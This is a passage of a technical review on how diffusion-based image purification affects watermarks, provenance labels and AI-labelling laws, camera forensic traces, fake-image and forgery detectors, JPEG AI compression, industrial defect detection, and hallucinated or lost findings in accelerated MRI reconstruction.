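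1 + p·log₂p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits of reliable information. At p = 0.44 this is about 0.01, so a sender who hides 10,000 bits could in principle get about 100 through, enough for a password. The study counts a message as destroyed once 20% of its bits are wrong, and at that rate the limit is 0.28, more than a quarter of the original capacity.

Robust watermarks such as PRC already use this kind of redundancy, and someone sending hidden instructions could use a similar code. Sanitising is therefore useful against large hidden files, such as whole pictures or programs, but much less reliable against a short message whose sender has planned for it.

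### Whose signal is lost

Robinette and colleagues say that their method applies directly to removing invisible watermarks, and GrIDPure, which removes artists' protective noise, is a modified DiffPure. The operation is the same in each case and does not require the consent of the signal's owner. Whether the result is a defence, an accident or a theft depends on who needed the signal.

| Signal | Who typically runs the purifier | Who benefits from the loss | Who is harmed by it |
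|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a classifier | The classifier's operator | The operator and its users | The attacker |
| Watermark or provenance record | An operator, often by accident | Usually nobody | The owner and anyone checking origin |
| Protective noise | Someone copying the picture | The copier | The artist |
| Hidden message | A network's security team | The network's owner | The sender |

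These judgements can change with the circumstances, since the sender of a hidden message might be a thief or a journalist's source trying to avoid surveillance. One purifier can also have several of these effects at once. A company that sanitises incoming pictures to stop malware may also strip the agency's watermark and an illustrator's protective noise, then store the results on a server that its staff use to train an image generator.

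Over time, a purifier that nobody updates may do more harm to legitimate signals than to hostile ones, even though it doesn't distinguish between them. Attackers and smugglers can study the purifier and send something new that survives it. The agency and the artist have already published their pictures, so they can't fix the weaknesses in those signals.

### What the law protects

Legislators have started to decide which of these signals to protect, and so far have concentrated on labels for AI-generated content. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but Kazempourradi and colleagues note that the law does not prescribe a method or a minimum performance.

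The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of EU amendments formally known as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Providers do not have to mark content already in circulation before 2 August, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, although the European Commission recommends doing so where possible.

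The European Commission also published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply. The Commission describes the code as voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026).

Article 50(2) requires marks to be added, but it does not require a platform that later filters a picture to preserve them. It also exempts systems that do not substantially alter their input, so the operator of a purifier could argue that its output needs no mark, even if a detector would classify the purified picture as synthetic.

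California and China have addressed removal more directly. In October 2025, California amended its AI Transparency Act to bar large online platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data or digital signatures. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies where compliance is technically feasible. China's labelling measures, in effect since 1 September 2025, require labels in the metadata of AI-generated files and forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal the required labels.

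The rules apply to removal done "knowingly" or "maliciously", so an operator who installs a purifier to stop attacks, and never considers what else it removes, might break neither. That excuse is weaker once the operator has learned that the purifier's output contains no manifest. The rules also cover only labels and provenance data, not an artist's protective noise or the faint pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in a photograph.

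## Camera traces and evidence of tampering

A camera leaves forensic traces in a photograph as a side effect of how it works, so the traces have no owner who would notice if they were removed. They become useful only when someone disputes the picture, which may happen years after a filter has processed it.

### How a camera marks a photograph

PRNU, the sensor's fixed pattern, is one of several traces a camera leaves in a picture. Another comes from the way it fills in colour. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel (red, green or blue), in a repeating two-by-two mosaic. The camera estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, so two-thirds of the values in the finished picture are estimates. Because these estimates are a kind of average, they vary less than the measured values and rarely take extreme values. The difference is invisible, but it repeats every two pixels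 across the whole picture.

If the camera saves the photograph as a JPEG, it also divides the picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks. It describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern, often to zero, which leaves a faint grid.

A forgery disturbs these regularities. If someone copies a second ambulance from another picture into the news agency's photograph, the pasted patch has its own noise, mosaic and JPEG grid. Even a patch from the same photograph rarely fits, because at a random position its mosaic lines up with its surroundings one time in 4, and its JPEG grid one time in 64.

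Tailanián and colleagues tested ten detectors that look for such breaks. Choi, Shin and Bammey, named after their developers, check whether the mosaic is consistent across the picture. ZERO finds where the grid starts by counting the wave patterns that compression has rounded to zero, then reports regions where the grid starts somewhere else. Splicebuster and Noiseprint filter out the visible scene and compare the remaining noise in different regions. TruFor combines a noise fingerprint of this kind with the visible picture. CAT-Net and Comprint focus on compression, and ManTraNet was trained on examples of many kinds of manipulation.

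Most of these detectors compare one part of a picture with the rest, so they have no difference to detect if a process gives the whole picture the same new texture.

### Forged photographs after purification

Tailanián and colleagues reasoned that a diffusion model trained on untouched photographs should rebuild a forged one without the breaks. They purified forged pictures from four public collections, once with a plain purifier and once with a guided one that pulls the output towards the input. Each detector produced a map of suspicious pixels, which they compared with the true forged area using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

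MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of forged and genuine pixels that the detector marks correctly. FP is the number of genuine pixels it marks as forged, and FN is the number of forged pixels it misses. A score of 1 means the detector's output matches the truth perfectly, 0 means the two are unrelated, and −1 means the output is the exact reverse of the truth.

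The table gives average scores for three of the collections, before and after the plain purifier. A dash means the detector scored below 0.1 on the original forgeries, so its score could not fall much.

| Detector | Korus | FAU | COVERAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.34 → 0.15 | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.44 → 0.28 |
| CAT-Net | – | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.27 → 0.16 |
| Choi | 0.20 → 0.01 | 0.30 → 0.02 | – |
| ManTraNet | 0.13 → 0.03 | – | 0.26 → 0.05 |
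| Splicebuster | 0.14 → 0.04 | – | – |
| Shin | – | 0.11 → 0.01 | – |
| ZERO | – | 0.28 → 0.00 | – |

Purification brought nine of these twelve scores below 0.1. TruFor kept 42% of its score on Korus and 64% on COVERAGE, and CAT-Net kept 58% on COVERAGE. TruFor may keep more of its score because it also examines the visible picture, which a purifier mostly preserves. But it lost nine-tenths of its score on FAU, so an investigator could not rely on it.

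Many of the detectors were weak even before purification. Noiseprint, Comprint and Bammey never reached 0.1 on these three collections, and the best score in the table is only 0.44. ZERO's score on FAU before purification is uncertain, because the main paper gives 0.59 and its supplement gives 0.28, although both report a score of about zero afterwards.

The results for the fourth collection, DSO-1, look like a mistake. TruFor's MCC on the original forgeries was −0.83, and five other detectors scored between −0.28 and −0.45. Tailanián and colleagues treated these as poor results and moved them to the supplement. But a detector that failed to find the forgeries would score about zero, and −0.83 means that TruFor's map was close to the exact opposite of the answer key. The most likely explanation is that they read the key the wrong way round, with genuine areas marked as forged. Reversing the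 key changes only the sign of the MCC, so TruFor would have scored 0.83 before purification and 0.29 after it, and CAT-Net would have fallen from 0.45 to almost zero. If this is right, TruFor's result on DSO-1 is the study's clearest example of purification removing most of the evidence that a good detector uses.

An ordinary denoising filter also removed evidence of tampering, though less than the plain purifier did. The filter reduced TruFor's score to 0.08 on FAU and 0.26 on Korus, compared with 0.04 and 0.15 for the purifier. The guided purifier left more evidence than the plain one on Korus, where TruFor still scored 0.21. This fits the earlier finding that guidance tends to restore whatever was in the input, including an attack.

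The purified pictures had lost forensic value, but this was hard to tell from how they looked. By NIQE, an automatic measure of how natural a picture looks, the plain purifier's output was more natural than the original forgeries in all four collections, and the guided purifier's output was more natural in three.

### Edits that regenerate the whole picture

A forger may remove this evidence without running a purifier, because some editing tools regenerate the whole picture. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to replace an object with AI. A spliced edit pastes the new pixels into the otherwise untouched original, while a fully regenerated edit keeps the generator's version of the entire picture. In one example, which adds skis to a photograph of a person, the regenerated version also has slightly different teeth, sunglasses and beard.

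Forgery detectors can find the altered region in spliced edits but struggle with fully regenerated ones, where no boundary remains between the camera's texture and the generator's. Detectors of AI-generated images can still recognise the regenerated picture as synthetic, but they classify the picture as a whole, so an investigator learns that it went through a generator but not whether the user removed a lamp post or added a weapon.

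Retraining forgery detectors on regenerated pictures helped. But the training edits had all replaced objects, and when Mareen and colleagues tested the detectors on edits in random places, the results suggested that the detectors had partly learned to mark objects rather than edits.

*DiffusionPrint* (Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos, 2026) uses a different signal, the faint fingerprint shared by regions that the same generator has filled in. A network can learn to recognise this fingerprint even after the decoder has rendered the whole picture again. Adding this signal to existing detectors improved localisation by up to 28% on edit shapes missing from their fine-tuning data. The camera's traces are still gone, so the method depends on the generator leaving usable traces of its own.

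### Real photographs that look synthetic

Laundering raises the opposite problem, because it leaves evidence that a genuine scene is fake. Mandelli and colleagues trained a detector to tell real faces from generated ones, then tested it on about 1,000 real photographs that they had passed through the autoencoders of four versions of Stable Diffusion. The detector, which had seen no laundered pictures in training, classified the large majority of them as synthetic, although they showed the same people as the originals and had almost no visible flaws.

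The frequency spectrum of the pictures helps explain this. The decoder enlarges a small code into a full-sized picture in stages, and each enlargement leaves a repeating pattern that appears as sharp peaks in the spectrum. These peaks appear in fully generated pictures and laundered photographs but not in real photographs. The rest of a laundered photograph's spectrum looks almost the same as a real photograph's. Mandelli and colleagues used such differences to train a second detector that separates laundered photographs from fully generated pictures. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) found that the autoencoder of a newer version, Stable Diffusion 3.5, still leaves peaks in laundered photographs, though fainter ones than in generated pictures.

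#### How much of the camera's trace remains

The program that identifies camera models was right for 96.15% of the original photographs. After laundering, its accuracy fell to 39.08% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 56.67% with version 2.1, 50.63% with XL and 50.56% with XL-turbo.

After laundering by the newer versions, the program's lowest accuracy was still about eleven times what random guessing among the 28 possible cameras would achieve. Mandelli and colleagues describe accuracy after this laundering as no better than a random guess, which would be true if there were only two possible cameras.

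The remaining traces are still much weaker evidence. If the program spreads its errors evenly over the other 27 models, then before laundering it is about 670 times as likely to name a particular model when that model took the picture as when another one did. After laundering, it is only 17 to 35 times as likely. A result that strong could help the police decide which of several phones to examine first, but it would be a poor basis for telling a court which phone took the picture.

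#### When investigators dismiss real abuse

Mandelli and colleagues are concerned about photographs of abuse, including child sexual abuse. If a detector classifies one of these photographs as synthetic, the picture may continue to circulate.

A real photograph means that there is a victim to find and protect, and a photographer to identify. If investigators wrongly believe that the picture is generated, they have less reason to look for either, and laundering has also weakened the camera trace that could have helped them find the photographer. A "synthetic" result from a detector is therefore weak grounds for closing such a case.

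Less serious cases can also do harm. *Deepfake Media Forensics* (Amerini, Barni and colleagues, 2024) describes an "impostor bias", a tendency to doubt genuine pictures and recordings because people know that AI can fake them. A detector that wrongly labels an authentic photograph as synthetic makes those doubts seem scientifically supported. If a purifier on the news agency's own servers caused the error, the agency might find it hard to defend its ambulance photograph.

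#### Newer detectors

Recent detectors are less affected by laundering. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, tested a simple classifier that uses the output of DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision model. It wrongly flagged 2.1% of real photographs as generated before laundering and 4.5% after. This is a much smaller increase than the one from 1% to 91% that Nebioglu and colleagues measured with another detector.

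Cozzolino and colleagues explain that the autoencoder's traces lie mostly in the finest detail, while their detector uses somewhat coarser patterns. A diffusion model alters those patterns too. The further they ran a photograph through a diffusion process before bringing it back, the more the detector's score moved towards "fake", even while the picture still showed the same scene. Regenerated pictures also varied less from one another than real photographs did.

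This suggests that purification could make a photograph look synthetic even to a detector that copes well with laundering. Cozzolino and colleagues used a process that adds no random noise and works on the autoencoder's code instead of on pixels, so their experiment does not test DiffPure directly.

### Purifying the input of a fake-image detector

Detectors of generated images are classifiers, and attackers can fool them with small perturbations. An operator might reasonably put a purifier in front of one. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested this defense in *Fragile Reconstruction* with three detectors that depend on the residual, the difference between an image and a generative model's reconstruction of it.

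All three rely on the idea that a diffusion model can reproduce generated pictures more accurately than photographs. A photograph contains grain and irregular texture that the model's prior does not account for, so its residual is larger.

DIRE runs the diffusion process in reverse to find the noise from which the model would have produced the picture x, then generates a reconstruction x̂ from that noise. The residual is the difference |x − x̂| at each pixel, and a trained classifier uses it to decide whether the picture is real.

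LaRE² avoids the full reconstruction. It encodes the picture as E(x), mixes random noise ε into the code once, and has the diffusion model ε_θ estimate that noise. The error map is the average, over several draws of ε, of

(ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t·E(x) + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε, t))²

where ᾱ_t sets the proportions of code and noise. A trained classifier receives this map together with the picture.

AEROBLADE uses only the autoencoder, with encoder E and decoder D, and needs no trained classifier. It measures the distance d(x, D(E(x))) between a picture x and its reconstruction, where d is LPIPS, the perceptual difference score used in the watermark studies. If the distance is below a threshold, AEROBLADE classifies the picture as generated.

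#### The result on ordinary pictures

Jiang and colleagues tested the detectors on pictures from four generators, mixed with equal numbers of real photographs. The detectors were reliable on untouched pictures, and DIRE was almost perfect on the generators it was trained on. The researchers then purified pictures that had not been attacked.

| Detector | Accuracy after purification | Share of the gap between guessing and perfection |
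|---|---|---|
| DIRE | 62.8% | 26% |
| AEROBLADE | 53.8% | 8% |
| LaRE² | 51.1% | 2% |

Two of the three detectors became almost useless, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. Purification also failed at its purpose. When Jiang and colleagues purified pictures they had attacked, accuracy stayed near 50% in most settings. The operator would lose the detector's normal performance and gain little protection.

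This conflict is more basic than the loss of a watermark. These detectors rely on the part of the picture that a generative model fails to reproduce, and a purifier works by replacing that part with the model's own version. A watermark, however, is a separate pattern from an attack, so an operator who knows the watermark can, at least in principle, protect it.

#### Why the residual disappears

The earlier example with a Gaussian prior shows how this can happen. Suppose the prior has a variance of λ = 0.0001 along a direction of fine texture, while real photographs have ten times as much, v = 0.001. A detector can use this excess variance to tell photographs from generated pictures.

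Now purify both kinds of picture with noise of variance σ² = 0.01. The purifier keeps a share k = λ/(λ + σ²) of what it finds, about 1%, and adds new variation from its prior. The variance of a purified photograph along that direction is

k²(v + σ²) + kσ²

The first term, which represents what remains of the original texture, is about 0.000001, and the second is about 0.000099. They add up to 0.0001, the model's expected variance. Generated pictures have this variance both before and after purification, so the purified photograph now has the same amount of texture as a fake.

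If real detectors lose their evidence in the same way, they should tend to classify purified photographs as synthetic, which would discredit genuine photographs. Jiang and colleagues do not report how the errors divide between real and generated pictures, so this remains a prediction. An accuracy near 50% could also come from a detector that labels everything real, which would let fakes through.

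#### How far the result extends

The figures need some caution because Jiang and colleagues give them as examples, one for each detector, without naming the generator or the noise level. The detectors were also trained on unpurified pictures, so retraining them on purified ones might recover some accuracy. The improvement would be limited, because a generator has partly made any purified photograph and it is no longer clear whether to call it "real".

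The damage probably depends on which generative model the purifier uses. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tested how well autoencoders reveal the pictures that their own generators made. With a generator's exact decoder, the test caught 94% to 100% of its pictures at a 5% false-alarm rate. With nearly identical versions of the decoder, it caught only 7% to 42%. Jiang and colleagues purified each set of attacked pictures with the generator that had made the fakes. If they did the same with unattacked pictures, their result may be close to the worst case, and a purifier built on an unrelated model might leave more of the evidence.

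Pandey also trained a detector using only real photographs and copies of them that had passed through an autoencoder. It performed as well as a detector trained on 162,000 generated pictures. But this training teaches the detector to label laundered photographs as fake. It detects whether a picture has passed through an autoencoder, which used to be a good sign that software had generated the scene but becomes less reliable as more cameras, editors and filters contain autoencoders.

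Ordinary handling also weakens such detectors. Resizing a picture and re-saving it as a JPEG, or blurring it mildly, lowered the performance of Pandey's detector by 19 to 27 percentage points. The evidence that purification removes is therefore often already damaged by the time a picture has been shared online.

### JPEG AI: the same loss without an attack or a defence

JPEG AI, an international standard since February 2025, could make regeneration part of saving a file. Like other learned compressors, it stores a short code from which a neural decoder rebuilds the picture. The software rounds the code before storing it, which makes slightly different pictures share the same code. This rounding takes the place of a purifier's noise. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (Bergmann, Brand and Riess, 2025) says the format offers impressive quality at about a tenth of the data rate of traditional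 JPEG. That gives phone makers and websites a good reason to adopt it.

The standard fixes the decoder's design, so pictures from different manufacturers will probably carry similar traces. Those traces come from a neural network instead of a camera.

#### Fake-image detectors

*Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues, 2024) tested nine detectors of generated images, counting variants, on images before and after compression. Compression strength is measured in bits per pixel. An uncompressed colour picture uses 24, so 0.12 bits per pixel means a file 200 times smaller. The table shows results averaged over the nine detectors.

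| Format | Real photographs judged fake | Generated pictures judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11% | 28% |
| JPEG AI, 0.12 bits per pixel | 72% | 14% |
| JPEG AI, 0.5 bits per pixel | 39% | 27% |
| JPEG AI, 1.0 bits per pixel | 28% | 30% |
| Traditional JPEG, highest quality tested | 9% | 47% |
| Traditional JPEG, lowest quality tested | 7% | 55% |

Traditional JPEG weakens a generator's traces, so detectors miss more fakes but rarely label a real photograph as fake. JPEG AI adds traces that resemble a generator's, so detectors label many more real photographs as fake. Under strong JPEG AI compression, they label almost everything as fake, which makes them appear better at catching fakes.

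Detectors classified 39% of real images as fake after compression at 0.5 bits per pixel, even though the compressed images scored 0.99 out of 1 for structural similarity to the originals, so poor image quality does not explain the effect. Cannas and colleagues found peaks in the compressed images' frequency spectra that resemble those left by image generators but are weaker. They attribute these peaks to the way the decoder upsamples the compressed representation.

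Suppose one in ten pictures arriving at a news desk is AI-generated. About 42% of the average detector's warnings would be correct on the original files, but only about 17% if all the files had been compressed with JPEG AI at 0.5 bits per pixel.

Individual detectors differed widely from the averages. At 1.0 bits per pixel, five of the nine flagged 8% or less of the real photographs, while one flagged 97%. A newsroom could avoid much of the problem by choosing its detector carefully, if the pictures it receives are not heavily compressed.

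Retraining helped only partly. Cannas and colleagues retrained one detector after compressing a fifth of its training pictures with JPEG AI. Its false alarm rate fell from 61% to 25% at 0.5 bits per pixel, but only from 96% to 65% at 0.12. The retrained detector also missed slightly more fakes among uncompressed pictures.

#### Forgery detectors

Cannas and colleagues also tested three programs that mark the forged area in a spliced picture. They scored the programs by F1, which is 1 when a program marks exactly the forged pixels and lower when it misses some or marks genuine ones.

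| Program | Original | JPEG AI, 0.12 bits per pixel | JPEG AI, 1.0 bits per pixel | Traditional JPEG, lowest quality tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| MMFusion | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| IFOSN | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

JPEG AI hid part of the forged area and made genuine parts of the picture look suspicious. At strong compression, it did far more damage than any traditional JPEG setting in the test. At 1.0 bits per pixel, the two formats were closer, and IFOSN, which was trained to withstand social-network compression, did better with JPEG AI than with traditional JPEG. The test did not compare the formats at equal file sizes, so it shows what each can do to the evidence but not which is worse at the same size.

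Social networks already compress and resize most shared pictures, which weakens forensic traces. Amerini and colleagues point out that this processing also leaves its own traces, which investigators can sometimes use to identify the networks a picture has passed through. JPEG AI's distinctive marks could be similarly useful.

#### Telling compression from generation

Bergmann and colleagues looked for a mark that separates a compressed photograph from a generated picture. Both come out of a neural decoder, but only a compressor rounds its code. If someone encodes the picture again, the new code should still show signs of that rounding. For each channel c of the code y, they calculate

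φ(y_c) = ⟨y_c, [y_c]⟩ / (‖y_c‖·‖[y_c]‖)

where [y_c] is the same channel rounded to whole numbers. This is the correlation between the code and its rounded version. It averaged 0.84 for generated pictures and 0.49 for the most strongly compressed photographs. One might expect rounding to raise the correlation, but strong compression sets whole channels to about zero, and those channels count as having no correlation.

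A simple classifier using these correlations recognised between 92% and 98% of the JPEG AI photographs, depending on the compression. It also recognised at least 94% of pictures from four diffusion generators, although it was trained on only one of them. For Glide, an older generator, it was right only 54% of the time. The method is therefore promising, but unsafe to rely on when the generator is unfamiliar.

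Bergmann and colleagues argue that investigators need simple measurements of this kind because they may have to defend their conclusions in court. It is much easier to explain to a judge how compression rounds numbers than why a network with millions of parameters classified a photograph as fake, especially when the defence can point out that an ordinary file format causes the same mistake.

Even a perfect test for JPEG AI compression would not recover the camera's traces. The compressed file may never have contained them, and unless the phone also keeps its raw sensor data, no earlier version exists. Cannas and colleagues see this as a reason to rely more on signed provenance. A phone could sign the compressed file when saving it, and the signature would remain valid however often people opened the file, as long as nobody changed it.

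## Real anomalies: defects, lesions and altered details

Factories use anomaly detectors to find rare faults, such as a scratched capsule or a patch of discoloured leather. The detector learns what good products look like and gives each new picture an anomaly score, which should be higher for faulty products. An attacker can alter a picture to lower the score of a faulty product or raise the score of a good one. A purifier placed before the detector would have to remove the attacker's changes but keep any fault.

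### A purifier in front of a defect detector

Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, tested this arrangement by putting DiffPure in front of CFA, one of the most accurate detectors at the time. They ran the pair on MVTec AD, a benchmark of 15 kinds of product and material. They measured AUC, the chance that the detector scores a faulty picture above a good one, which is 50% for guessing. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, half the limit in the ImageNet tests.

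| Purification steps (of 1,000) | Toothbrushes, no attack | Toothbrushes, attacked | All 15 categories, no attack | All 15 categories, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 32.2% | 93.2% | 22.7% |
| 25 | 95.0% | 47.8% | 89.6% | 42.4% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 50.6% | 85.3% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 74.7% | 34.2% | 78.7% | 53.2% |
| 200 | 47.5% | 9.4% | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| 300 | 36.4% | 19.7% | 63.0% | 49.6% |

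Light purification keeps the faults but leaves much of the attack, and heavy purification removes the faults too. For toothbrushes, the detector's score under attack never exceeded 51% at any setting. At 300 steps, the detector did worse than guessing even on unattacked toothbrushes, because it tended to rate purified faulty brushes as more normal than purified good ones. DiffPure's ImageNet setting corresponds to about 150 steps if the noise schedules match, and many of the faults have disappeared by then.

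The scores behind these averages differ widely between products. At 50 steps, the score for bottles was 98.9% without an attack and 95.2% with one, so the defence worked for bottles. For screws, just five steps lowered the score on unattacked pictures from 95.5% to 64.2%. The gap may arise because a broken bottle changes far more of the picture than a damaged screw thread does. An operator who tested a purifier only on bottles would badly underestimate its effect on screws.

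### One model for both jobs

Cao and colleagues concluded that no setting would make DiffPure separate the fault from the attack. Their alternative, AdvRAD, removes both and treats the removal of a fault as the sign that there was one. It works as follows:

1. Developers train a diffusion model only on pictures of good products.
2. The system adds k = 100 steps' worth of noise to the picture x under inspection, in the same way as DiffPure, to give x_k.
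3. The model estimates the noise, and the system subtracts it in one go: x̃ = (x_k − √(1−ᾱ_k)·ε_θ(x_k, k)) / √ᾱ_k.
4. The system compares x with x̃ at full, half, quarter and eighth size, then averages and smooths the squared differences.
5. The anomaly score is the largest departure from the differences that good products usually produce.

As before, ε_θ is the model's estimate of the noise, and ᾱ_k sets the proportions of picture and noise. The model was trained on images without scratches, so it rebuilds a scratched capsule as an intact one, and comparing the original with the reconstruction reveals the scratch. To hide the scratch, an attacker must get the model to reproduce it, which is much harder than fooling an ordinary detector.

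AdvRAD's average score on MVTec AD was 93.9% without an attack and 81.1% with one. On two other industrial benchmarks, the corresponding scores were 96.3% and 81.3% for ViSA, and 93.2% and 87.8% for BTAD. AdvRAD scored much higher than DiffPure with CFA, although CFA alone scored about five points higher than AdvRAD on unattacked MVTec pictures.

AdvRAD works poorly on some materials and objects. On unattacked carpets, it scored 73.8%, while CFA alone scored 99.4%, perhaps because carpet fibres vary too much for the model to rebuild them accurately. Under attack, AdvRAD scored only 38.9% on cables and 39.0% on pills. At 300 steps, DiffPure with CFA scored higher on both, with 63.4% and 44.4%.

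The defence is also weaker against an attacker who accounts for its random noise. On ViSA, that attacker lowered the average score from 81.3% to 73.9%, and the score for candles from 63.3% to 46.2%. Cao and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee for a version of AdvRAD that averages over noise, but they report it only for changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.2. If both figures use the same pixel scale, changing every pixel value in one of their pictures by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 3.5.

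AdvRAD needs many defect-free products that look alike, and the original picture to compare with the rebuilt one. Hospitals often have neither, because healthy bodies vary far more than manufactured parts such as screws, and a fast scan may not produce a picture until a model has filled in the missing data.

### Scans built from incomplete measurements

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner does not record pixels. It records spatial frequencies, which describe how strongly the picture varies at each scale and in each direction, and it collects them one line at a time. The usual description is

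y = Ax + e

where x is the true picture, A is the measurement process, e is noise and y is what the scanner records. With a full set of frequencies, a standard calculation turns y back into a picture. Collecting the full set is slow, patients move, and scanner time is expensive, so hospitals often collect fewer lines. Fourfold acceleration means collecting about a quarter of them.

Many pictures then fit the same measurements, and the software has to choose one. Older methods favor simple pictures, for example ones with few edges. Learned methods favor pictures that resemble the scans in their training data. They usually give a cleaner result, but they can show normal anatomy where the patient's is abnormal.

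Researchers call the resulting errors hallucinations. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration explain that the term covers removed structures as well as invented ones. Doctors can usually recognise older kinds of scanning error, such as the streaks around a metal implant, but a hallucination looks like anatomy. In one of their examples, a neural network enlarged a low-resolution CT scan, turning a single loop of bowel into two and adding something that looked like plaque. Neither error was apparent until the researchers compared the result with a normal-resolution scan.

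### Lost and invented findings

Some of the first clear evidence came from the fastMRI challenges, in which teams reconstructed scans from reduced data. In the 2019 knee challenge, every entry began to miss signs of disease or injury at eightfold acceleration, according to Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020) in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*. Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, report that the missed findings included a meniscal tear (damage to the cartilage that cushions the knee) and small bony growths. They add that several radiologists in the 2020 brain challenge considered none of the eightfold reconstructions clinically acceptable.

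Many of the best entries in 2020 also produced false features. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) reports that some hallucinations turned abnormal structures into seemingly normal ones. Such errors are especially dangerous because a doctor has no reason to question a healthy-looking scan.

A finding can be lost because the reduced measurements no longer contain it, or because they contain it faintly and the model fails to rebuild something so unusual. Retraining can help only in the second case. Calivá and colleagues searched for small synthetic features that a network failed to reconstruct, then trained the network to keep them. Afterwards, a separate classifier missed fewer real knee abnormalities in the reconstructed scans, so at least some of the earlier loss came from the model. This agrees with the rare-detail calculation for strong signals.

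Small changes in the input can also affect the reconstructed image. *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (2022) describes a knee scan at eightfold acceleration in which a rotation of 4.9 degrees blurred the region around a ligament. A doctor might then mistake a mild sprain for a tear.

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, provoked such errors deliberately. They looked for tiny changes to the measurements that would make a network draw a short white line in the middle of the picture and leave everything else unchanged. The network often altered other parts of the picture too, adding folds that did not exist to some brains and changing the shape of some knee joints. For brain scans, reconstruction with one network multiplied the difference between the altered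 and unaltered pictures by roughly sixty on average, and with a second network by about eight.

Buğday and colleagues suggest that ordinary noise could cause similar errors. Their experiment does not establish this, because they chose each change to push the network in a particular direction, and random noise rarely does that. They also relied on their own judgment of the false structures instead of asking radiologists. Still, the networks amplified the attack and made it look like tissue, which is a reason to doubt that a generative model will clean up attacks.

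### What radiologists see

Reader studies, in which doctors assess the images, give better evidence about practical harm. *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (Arefeen, Levac and colleagues, 2025) tested a diffusion model on brain scans of newborns in intensive care. Two specialists each compared 36 pairs of images, with one image in each pair made from full measurements and the other rebuilt by the model from about two-thirds of those measurements. The percentages below are out of 72 scores.

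| Compared with the full scan | None | Slight | More than slight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures missing from the rebuilt picture | 71 (98.6%) | 1 (1.4%) | 0 |
| Structures added to the rebuilt picture | 60 (83.3%) | 9 (12.5%) | 2 (2.8%) |

(The published percentages for added structures leave out one score.) The readers reported additions about eleven times as often as removals, which may be partly because an extra structure is easier to notice than a missing faint one.

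In a separate blind test, the same specialists rated how clearly they could see each part of the brain on a scale from 1 to 3. The average rating fell from 3.0 to 2.5 for the brain stem and from 2.9 to 2.5 for the cerebellum. Arefeen and colleagues consider the rebuilt scans adequate for clinical use. They may be right for this mild acceleration, but the test did not check whether particular lesions survived.

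*Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in an emergency department and on hospital wards. Two radiologists read 66 examinations, each recorded with both a ten-minute protocol and a two-minute protocol that used machine learning. They agreed on the main diagnosis in 65. In the remaining one, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan also used thicker slices in slightly different positions, so the learned reconstruction may not have been responsible. With one such case in 66, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 8%.

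Larger studies are moderately reassuring. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, eight readers assessed 120 cases, and their detection of significant cancers showed no statistically significant drop even at sixfold acceleration. It did trend downward (p = 0.08), which the researchers interpret as a sign that accuracy may begin to decline around that speed. At threefold acceleration, the readers thought the AI-reconstructed images looked better than the full scans.

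*Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* reports that doctors strongly preferred learned reconstructions of brain scans taken after tumour surgery. On one type of scanner, the reconstruction occasionally changed whether an individual doctor saw remaining tumour. The doctors' preference does not show whether such a change corrected a mistake or introduced one.

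### Why an average score misses a lesion

Most researchers test reconstruction with automatic scores rather than doctors' assessments. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found only 18 that recorded both an automatic score and a reader's assessment of the same data. They classified the studies mainly from titles and abstracts, so the true number may be higher. None of the studies reported how well automatic scores of learned reconstructions matched doctors' diagnostic ratings.

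A short calculation shows how little the most common score can reveal. PSNR depends on the average squared error over the whole scan. Suppose a lesion fills a share f of the brain, and the squared error inside it is r times as large as elsewhere. Compared with a scan in which the lesion has only the ordinary error, PSNR falls by

10·log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

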